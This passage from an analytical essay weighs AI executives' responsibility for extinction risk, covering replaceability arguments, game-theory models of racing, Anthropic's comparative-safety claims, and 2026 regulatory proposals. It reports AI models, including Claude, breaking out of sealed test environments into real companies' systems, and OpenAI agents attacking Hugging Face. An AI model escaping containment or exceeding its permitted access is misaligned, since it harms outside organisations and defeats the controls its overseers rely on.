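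The ruling is also a limited precedent. The barrister Josie Walker (2019) said in a talk that the judge decided the planning application on its merits, whereas courts in many leading climate cases only review whether an official acted lawfully. Preston wrote that the mine's planning, visual and social impacts were enough to refuse it, with its emissions as a further reason. His reasoning still had some influence. Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case* reports that the state's planning commission rejected another large coal mine, the Bylong project, on similar climate grounds later that year.

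The Hague Court of Appeal gave substitution more weight in *Milieudefensie v Shell*. Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, won a 2021 order requiring Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030. This included scope 3 emissions, which for an oil company come mainly from customers burning its products. The appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. According to Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024*, the court considered a scope 3 order ineffective because other companies could take over Shell's business of buying and reselling oil and gas. It also found no agreed standard for how quickly an oil and gas company has to cut emissions.

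In *Shell Plc v Milieudefensie* (2024), the Hague Court of Appeal found that human rights and an unwritten standard of care oblige Shell to reduce its emissions, but it refused to order a 45 percent cut, as Stibbe's *No reduction order for Shell on appeal* explains. The court treated climate protection as primarily a job for legislators and governments, while accepting that companies may have a responsibility too. It also commented on Shell's planned new investments, and Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024) suggests that these comments leave room for a new case.

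The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts faced different questions. Preston was deciding whether to allow a new coal mine, while the Dutch judges were deciding whether an order against one company would work. Their point about substitution concerned fuel that Shell buys and resells. If a reseller leaves the market, another company can still sell the same fuel. Training a more capable AI model is more like opening a mine, while building an app on another company's model is more like reselling.

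In its 2018 ruling in *Urgenda*, a climate case against the Dutch state, the Hague court had itself warned that this kind of argument would let every state refuse to act by pointing out that other states were not acting. Preston quotes its conclusion that this consequence "cannot be accepted".

The executives' argument that someone else would build it anyway is stronger for AI than for fossil fuels. Each tonne of carbon dioxide does some damage, so if one producer stops and others replace only part of its output, the climate is still better off. But extinction either happens or does not, and one developer may be enough to cause it. If any one of five companies could build the fatal system, stopping four of them might reduce the risk only slightly.

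### How quickly rivals catch up

AI companies that argue someone else would build it anyway should be able to produce the kind of evidence Preston asked for. For the leading companies, the evidence from 2026 supports this argument. Nolan reports Marks's observation that models "from multiple developers" had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore both building systems with dangerous abilities. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. If Anthropic had closed that week, OpenAI would probably have continued.

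Competitors have also caught up faster over time. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google and Anthropic took about a year to release models that matched it. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

Followers learn from leaders by reading their papers, hiring their staff and finding out which methods work. A four-month gap behind an active leader therefore doesn't show that the follower would arrive only four months later if the leader stopped, and the delay could be much longer. The gap is even weaker evidence of what would happen if all the leaders stopped.

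Capital would probably be easy to replace. In September 2026 Anthropic was reportedly seeking a stock market valuation close to $2 trillion and OpenAI one of more than $1 trillion, so investors evidently have money for whichever company remains. Chips and researchers are scarcer. If a company closed and its rivals took over its data centres and staff, the rivals might even speed up. If the researchers left the industry, as Coxon did, rivals would have to find or train others. AI companies clearly value their best researchers far more than others. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

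Governments can also stop a competitor from building what one company declines to build. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 the White House used national security powers to force two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. It could presumably do the same to another American company's models, but it has no such authority over a lab in China.

The evidence suggests that if one leading company stopped, a rival would replace it within months. This is a real but incomplete defence of continuing, because in the earlier example three extra months of safety research would prevent about 43 million expected deaths, while waiting would cause at most 16 million. The executives' case is weaker still if several leading companies could stop together, because nobody knows how fast the remaining companies would move without them.

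### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who give the replaceability reply treat rivals' actions as fixed, but rivals also watch one another. Häggström compares "someone else will do it", combined with commercial incentives, to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A more hopeful game is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather hunt the stag if the other does too, but a hunter who tries for the stag alone catches nothing.

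Suppose that two identical companies can each race or hold back. The risk of extinction is 2 percent if both hold back, 20 percent if one races and 25 percent if both race. Extinction would kill both executives too. Surviving is worth 1 to each executive, and winning the race adds a prize *W*, which the two share equally if they make the same choice. An executive's payoff is his chance of survival multiplied by the sum of 1 and his share of the prize. These figures are invented.

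| Outcome for one executive | W = 0.1 | W = 0.3 | W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| He races alone | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.60 |
| He holds back alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both race | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.13 |

If winning is worth as much to him as the rest of his life, he should race no matter what his rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If winning is worth 0.3 times as much, he should do whatever his rival does, and the game is a stag hunt. If it is worth only 0.1 times as much, he should hold back even if his rival races, because joining in would add five percentage points to his chance of dying. With these risks, the game is a stag hunt whenever winning is worth between about 0.13 and 0.58 times as much as the rest of his life.

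People who expect to die in the catastrophe are therefore more likely to be in a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. To be in a prisoner's dilemma, an executive would have to value winning more than half as much as staying alive, which would be strange for someone who is already rich and famous. But an executive may also value winning highly for unselfish reasons, if he thinks a rival's victory would be terrible for humanity. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly. Two well-meaning companies that distrust each other can then end up in a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not their distrust is justified.

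In a prisoner's dilemma, promises to slow down are not enough, because each side gains by breaking them. Racing has to carry a penalty. If the prize is worth 1, a penalty of slightly more than 0.13 would make racing alone less attractive than holding back together, turning the dilemma into a stag hunt.

In a stag hunt, confidence that a rival will hold back may be enough reason for an executive to do the same. When the prize is 0.3, he should hold back if he thinks there is more than about a 42 percent chance that his rival will. Public commitments and outside inspections can raise that confidence, while an executive who keeps saying that everyone will race regardless can lower it and help make his prediction come true.

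Some people at AI companies have publicly supported slowing down together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said he favours both voluntary slowing and binding rules, and in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called for tools to slow automated AI development. This support does not show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because players in one would also prefer that everyone slow down. A better test would be whether one company slowed down after its main rival had credibly done so.

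Neither game fits a rival who sees no danger. Such a rival thinks he loses nothing by racing, so an executive who fears extinction cannot count on him to hold back. Häggström thinks people are too quick to assume this about China, since its leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American leaders to destroy the world. If a rival doubts the danger, an executive has a strong reason to convince him that it is real, but that will be harder while the executive's own company is racing.

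## Is it enough to be the safer developer?

According to the replaceability reply, a company does no extra harm by continuing to build. Amodei (2026) makes a bolder claim for Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the company was founded on the belief that a carefully run developer could lower the overall risk from AI below what it would be without that developer. If this comparative-safety reply is true, Anthropic's marginal risk is negative, and closing the company would lead to more deaths on average. A chief executive who believed it could cite his own 25 percent estimate as a reason to carry on.

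### How a careful company might lower the risk

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) relies mainly on the claim that safety researchers need the most advanced models. The worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. Anthropic also expects that if very large models are dangerous, only experiments on them will produce convincing evidence.

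Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that safety-minded research could hasten the arrival of dangerous technology, but that too much caution could leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. It said that it generally did not publish research aimed at making models more capable. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

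This argument shows that safety researchers need access to advanced models, but not that they need to build them before anyone else. Researchers a few months behind the leader would still study systems much like the leader's. Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022, after ChatGPT's public release but before Claude's. Outside groups can also study a developer's models, though only as far as the developer lets them.

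Amodei's later essays put more weight on influence. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", rivals adopt published safety methods and copy responsible practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He also expects a successful company to be heard outside the industry. Big Technology's 2025 profile, *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, reports that he hoped Anthropic's growing size would help him influence the industry's direction. By then he was already arguing publicly for limits on chip exports to China and against a ten-year ban on AI regulation.

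Being heard does not guarantee being heeded, as Anthropic found when the White House forced two of its models offline in June 2026.

The researcher Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, found the 2023 document unpersuasive, saying it did not explain why other laboratories would take notice of Anthropic's safety work or how the company would resist the enormous incentives to go faster. The Race to the Top is an answer to his first complaint. The second has become more pressing now that public shareholders have paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic's shares.

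### Founders who distrusted the leader

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each started by people who distrusted a leading AI company. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. Four months later he announced xAI and argued that a "maximally curious" AI would be safer than what OpenAI and Google were building.

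In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that the leaders of AI companies were already warning about the danger of AI before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. He is answering cynics who suspect that the founders talk about danger to sell their products. The early warnings are good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but much weaker evidence that each of them was right to think his own company would improve matters.

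### Safety gained minus speed added

A company can make the world safer through its research and example, but it can also make the world more dangerous by causing powerful systems to be built sooner. The argument that it is the safer developer holds only if the first effect is larger.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of extinction is 25 percent without the company. Its research and example would lower this to 21 percent if AI arrived on the same date. But the company also brings dangerous systems forward by *t* years, which leaves less time for everyone's safety research. If that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the chance of extinction with the company is

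R = 21% ÷ 0.9ᵗ.

If the company brings AI forward by about ten months, R is 23 percent. Its safety work lowers the probability of extinction by four percentage points and its speed raises it by two, so the company's existence prevents 166 million expected deaths. If it brings AI forward by 20 months, it prevents none.

The answer depends on how much the time lost by speeding up AI would have reduced the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce it. An executive who believes that slowing down would save many lives has to accept that speeding up would lead to many deaths. If "greatly" means that two years would halve the risk, bringing AI forward by only six months would cancel the four-point gain.

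### Better than absence

Now suppose the company does lower the risk from 25 to 23 percent, but the risk would fall to 15 percent if it and its rivals all slowed down. These figures are also invented, and the example counts the whole risk as extinction.

| Situation | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The company does not exist | 25% | 2.08 billion |
| The company builds at the front of the field | 23% | 1.91 billion |
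| The company and its rivals slow down | 15% | 1.25 billion |

The company can truthfully say that the world is safer with it than without it, but expected deaths are still 664 million higher than they would be in a joint slowdown. Similarly, a hospital whose surgeons never wash their hands may save more patients than no hospital would, but that doesn't justify the surgeons' failure to wash their hands.

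The philosopher Joe Horton discusses a similar case in "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017). Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can save one or both, but you would lose your arms in either rescue. You may refuse, because the sacrifice is so great. But if you go in, it would be wrong to save only one child when you could save both with no further sacrifice. Anthropic's founders likewise had no duty to start a company, but they cannot justify everything it does by showing that the world would be worse if they had never started it.

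A joint slowdown is harder to bring about than the rescue of the second child, because Anthropic cannot make its rivals join and slowing down would cost it money. It is therefore responsible only for how its actions change the chance of a slowdown. With these figures, an action that raised that chance by 25 percentage points would lower the risk by two points, as much as the company's existence does. A company that lowered the chance by 25 points, perhaps by convincing its rivals that they had to race, would cancel the two-point reduction from its existence.

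Anthropic could also drop slightly behind the leader without anyone's agreement. Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully. Suppose being a few months behind reduced the safety gain from four points to three, and the risk added by speed from two points to half a point. The risk would then be 22.5 percent instead of 23, or 42 million fewer expected deaths. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic is running a race to superintelligence alongside the race to the top and drawing its rivals into both.

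Amodei's comparison with a world without Anthropic also concerns his 2021 decision to found the company. He now has to justify building the next model. The safety research Anthropic has already published would survive if the company closed tomorrow, so the case for the next model depends only on how much more it would improve safety and how much more it would speed up AI development.

### Evidence that good practice spreads

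In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, but Anthropic's rivals had another reason to write their policies: the British government had asked the leading companies to publish them before its AI summit in November 2023.

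A clearer case came in September 2026, when Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic's systems. Altman replied that this was a good idea and that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei also notes that several AI companies later signed an accord at the White House that recommended similar steps. But copying a promise is easier than carrying it out, and Mowshowitz says the laboratories have so far given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

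Alignment research also spreads. In October 2023 Anthropic researchers applied sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, to a small language model. In mid-2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind published work applying them to larger models. An independent group had published similar results shortly before Anthropic, so the idea might have spread anyway. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment and published what they found. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic has also been working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

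Some safety research also speeds up AI development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Amodei co-wrote an influential 2017 paper on the method, which OpenAI later used to make ChatGPT. Anthropic says RLHF was safety research, but acknowledges a long debate about whether it "really" was, since it also makes models worth more money. Anthropic may be right, but RLHF helped start the commercial race that Amodei now wants to slow.

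### Safety ratings

The newest independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A panel of outside experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01. OpenAI did best on risk assessment. Meta rose to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed.

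The ranking supports Amodei's belief that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. The founders, except Musk, also do better than one might expect, since Anthropic now ranks above OpenAI, and OpenAI above Google DeepMind. The institute is unlikely to be biased in Anthropic's favour, because its president, Max Tegmark, is one of the company's harshest critics.

But the panel graded how companies behave, while the comparative-safety reply is about how much one company changes the danger to everyone. A company could deserve the highest grade and still make the world less safe by speeding up its competitors. C+ is also not a high grade for a company whose product might kill everyone. In the previous edition, every company received a D or an F for existential safety, according to Fortune (2025).

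Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. If rivals adopt Anthropic's precautions, they may also follow it when it becomes less careful.

### Evidence that the company adds speed

Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, found that most of the speedup probably comes from AI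 systems doing AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

When one company doubles its pace, the whole field does not necessarily advance faster. Mowshowitz says the finding is consistent with what OpenAI reports about itself, and if OpenAI would have reached the same point on the same date anyway, Anthropic has done little to speed up the field. But this defence fits badly with the Race to the Top, because it would be odd if Anthropic could influence its rivals' safety practices but not how fast they build. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and calls this a real tension.

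Anthropic seems to have moved towards the front of the race. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. It later released models, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is now asking for a slower race while winning it. This does not prove bad faith, since the leader also has the most to lose by slowing down. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and holding back the first Claude in 2022 is a real example.

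Even the recruitment that Amodei is proud of can speed up AI development. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). He worked at both companies on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and better pretraining makes models more capable. A reputation for safety attracts people who do this work as well as safety researchers.

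Anthropic's precautions have also failed in practice. Digital Trends reports that during a cybersecurity test, Claude broke out of an environment that should have been sealed and gained access to the systems of three real companies. Amodei says incidents elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic, were less severe than the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. That comparison favours Anthropic, but sealing a test environment is a fairly basic precaution, and superintelligence would presumably be harder to contain than Claude.

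Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is more damaging. If nobody knows how to make such a system safe, it may not matter much whether the most careful company builds it. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic considered a pessimistic scenario in which the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. It said it should act as though this might be true unless it had sufficient evidence against it. In that scenario, its job would be to "sound the alarm". If the problem were almost that hard, it might work on safety and on halting AI progress in the meantime.

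Amodei could say that he sounded the alarm in September 2026 when he called for the industry to slow down. Doubling the pace of development is harder to reconcile with the company's rule, given what Hubinger says about the state of the research.

### Tegmark's charge

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Tegmark accused its leaders of warning in public that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could lead to human extinction within a decade, while in private they go "pedal to the metal" and boast about it to prospective investors as a "competitive advantage" (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*, 2026). David Sacks, an investor who wants faster AI development and agrees with Tegmark on little else, also says Anthropic is racing towards self-improving AI faster than anyone.

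Tegmark has little basis for calling this private. Amodei had written in September that self-improvement was starting to happen at Anthropic, and METR published its findings two weeks before the share sale. Information shared with prospective investors is also unlikely to stay secret.

The accusation that Anthropic is racing has more support. METR's findings confirm that it sped up sharply, but METR began its work before Amodei called for a slowdown, so the findings don't show whether he has acted on that call. When trading opened, he promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that Jasmine Sun of the New York Times expects the company to spend the proceeds of the share sale on computing power to reach self-improvement before its rivals. In The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*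 (2026), Coxon says that Anthropic plans to begin full self-improvement as early as 2027 and that it should refuse to do so. The company's actions next year will be better evidence of whether it is racing than anything said at the share sale.

### Does Amodei think only Anthropic can do it?

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that Amodei considers AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. In an interview the following month, Amodei called this an outrageous lie and said he had never suggested anything like it. Sun makes a related claim, that Amodei thinks human survival depends on his company getting to superintelligence before "less responsible" competitors. In a post quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark describes a camp that thinks this way, whose members regard superintelligence as inevitable and conclude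 that their own company or country should build it first.

Amodei rejects that description in his November essay. He writes that the purpose of the Race to the Top is to show that responsible practices are possible and to get the rest of the industry to adopt them, not to hurry to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. This is a good answer to Huang, because if Amodei thought that only Anthropic could build AI safely, he would have little reason to share its methods or to propose laws that would let its competitors continue under the same rules.

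This only partly answers Sun and Tegmark. Amodei also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so he does care who wins, at least between countries. When he says that other companies could build AI safely too, he assumes that somebody can. Hubinger's admission puts that assumption in doubt for superintelligence, whoever builds it.

### What would show whether the reply is true

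The reply makes several claims that observers could check, at least roughly.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research needs a developer at the front | Anthropic's newest models lead to safety methods that nobody could have found on older ones | Groups with older models or outside access find the same methods |
| Good practice spreads | Rivals adopt costly practices soon after Anthropic does, without a law requiring them | Rivals copy only announcements, or copy Anthropic's retreats |
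| The company adds little speed | Rivals keep to their schedules whatever Anthropic does | Rivals hurry when Anthropic releases a model and relax when it delays one |
| The company would stop if it had to | Anthropic names its conditions for stopping in advance and keeps to them at a cost | Anthropic meets a condition it has named and carries on |

The last row matters because Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely or how the company would find out if it couldn't. One case to watch may be Anthropic's scaling policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks from her reading of the policy and METR's report that the company has crossed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has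 promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

An executive who relies on the comparative-safety reply should, I would argue on the public's behalf, have to publish his evidence.

He is asking people to accept a danger because it is smaller than the alternative, but they cannot judge whether it is when his company holds most of the evidence. A developer who says that his presence makes everyone safer should have to prove it, like the mining company in the Rocky Hill case.

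Anthropic has a serious objection to full disclosure. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he says publishing the causes of the acceleration would be commercially harmful and risk "handing out a roadmap" for others to go faster. If he is right, an executive could not prove how much his company speeds up AI development without speeding it up further.

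That justifies keeping training methods secret, but the public doesn't need those to assess the reply. Amodei could publish his estimate of how many months sooner dangerous systems will arrive because of Anthropic, and the conditions under which the company would stop, without teaching a rival how to train a model. Independent evaluators could check the confidential details and publish their conclusions. METR did roughly this and could say which of its findings depended on redacted evidence, though Anthropic decided what to redact.

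Amodei could also estimate the probability for a world without Anthropic. His 25 percent was for a world with the company in it, and the comparative-safety reply depends on how much higher the second figure would be. Even with a rough answer, such as "between 26 and 40 percent", critics could see how much good he thinks Anthropic does and dispute it.

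## Do the numbers require support for binding rules or a joint slowdown?

An executive who says that others would build it anyway, or that his company is safer than the others, is blaming much of the danger on his rivals. A law can bind those rivals, which he can't do himself. If competition prevents him from stopping, a rule that slowed every company at once would remove that obstacle, because nobody would gain a lead from it. If his company really is the most careful, he has another reason to want the rule, since it would move the careless companies towards his own standard.

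Both replies therefore weaken the case for stopping alone and strengthen the case for backing regulation. Neither excuses Amodei for staying out of the debate over regulation. OpenAI would probably fill the gap within months if he stopped building models, but no rival would take over his lobbying for a safety law.

An executive's support would be worth giving even if it had only a small effect. In the earlier invented figures, a joint slowdown lowers the risk of extinction from 23 to 15 percent. If his full backing made the necessary law one percentage point more likely to pass, it would lower the risk by 0.08 percentage points, which means 6.6 million fewer expected deaths. He would have to pay for some lobbyists and put up with some ill feeling in the industry.

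This duty covers only rules that the executive has good reason to think would lower the risk, and a badly drafted bill may not. It is strongest for people who have both given a high probability of extinction and blamed competition. Someone who honestly thinks the danger is small can oppose a slowdown without contradicting himself, though he may be wrong about the danger.

### What the executives have asked for

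Anthropic used to ask legislators mainly for transparency rules that would require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this was no longer enough and proposed treating AI models like aircraft. An outside body would test large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed. He added that AI might soon resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than an aeroplane, and that stricter rules might then be necessary.

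The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, though it says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories listed by Fortune (2026) include Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company. Its statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, says that at some point AI development may accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement".

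In September the requests became firmer. Pachocki publicly supported binding rules as well as voluntary slowing, and on 9 September, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. A company can take the first step alone, but Amodei noted that parts of the second are "legally challenging" without government help, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

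Altman said he agreed that the industry needs to pace the frontier. After the attack on Hugging Face, he had already told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Musk wrote that Amodei was right and, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026), reposted an old warning of his own. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, was the exception, although his chief scientist had signed the July letter. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

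On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October, and on 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation in the second part of his essay. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, these would require a company to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, whereas most existing rules start at release.

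| Proposal (2026) | What a company would have to do | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June | Submit large models to outside tests, protect them from theft, report incidents | The government, at or after release |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Nothing yet | Nobody |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September | Admit evaluators; later, keep to agreed limits on pace | Nobody, until governments act |
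| White House accord, September | Keep internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Test models, publish safety plans, accept registered evaluators, report incidents | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, November | Assess risks before training, admit evaluators, wait before using a new model to build the next, meet safety thresholds | A qualified agency, at training, internal use or release |

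The most novel of these ideas is the waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic already follows a version of this rule, but its wait is only 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei is therefore asking Congress to impose a delay at least four times as long as the one his company has chosen for itself. A critic could call that half-hearted, but it is also what one would expect if competition is the real obstacle, since a longer wait puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals have to wait too.

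### Anthropic's October draft

Amodei's essays and his company's draft bill ask for rather different things. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing over $1 billion in damage or leaving more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

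Mother Jones objects that a model which might kill only a few people would fall outside the bill. For extinction, the larger problem is the requirement that the danger be "imminent". Britain's Health and Safety Executive also draws a line at 50 deaths, but it treats a chance of one in 5,000 a year as intolerable even when no accident is imminent. Hubinger's risk of more than 10 percent within a decade is roughly 50 times higher a year, yet a judge could reasonably find on most days of that decade that nothing was imminent. By the time the danger was obvious enough to satisfy the bill, the model might already have escaped.

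The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says this contradicts the company's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The two conflict only if the draft is not a strong federal law, which is what the critics say. By November Amodei had changed his position again. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and he says that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued.

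In October, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. He was much harsher after the November essay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic has used its influence to support exactly one federal bill, and that the bill did none of the sensible things in the essay. He does not believe the draft was a mistake, and he thinks the company wants to race with as little democratic oversight as possible.

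A milder explanation is that Anthropic drafted what it thought Congress might pass, and its chief executive then described what he would prefer. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the leak had put the company on the defensive, so the essay may also have been a response to criticism. Bullock suggested testing this by having somebody write the bill the essay describes and having Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it. Observers can also check whether Amodei keeps his promise to make advocating for the five principles one of his top priorities.

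### Letters, lobbying and political money

The companies' records before 2026 differ more than their recent statements do. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary federal partnership that would shield companies from state laws. So OpenAI was not supporting binding rules at either the state or the federal level. Its September 2026 call for mandatory regulation is a real change of position, if the company keeps to it.

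Anthropic was more ambivalent about SB 1047. In July 2024 it asked for amendments, including one to remove the state's power to enforce the law before any harm had occurred. After legislators weakened the bill, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though it was not certain. Newsom vetoed it. Amodei now asks Congress to create a similar power to step in before a disaster. He explains the change by saying that nobody knew in 2024 what form the risks would take. This is a fair reason for a different policy, but he had told his Fortune audience about a 10 or 20 percent risk a year before that letter, and enforcing a law after the harm is no use if the harm is extinction.

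Musk, to his credit, publicly supported SB 1047 even though it would have applied to xAI.

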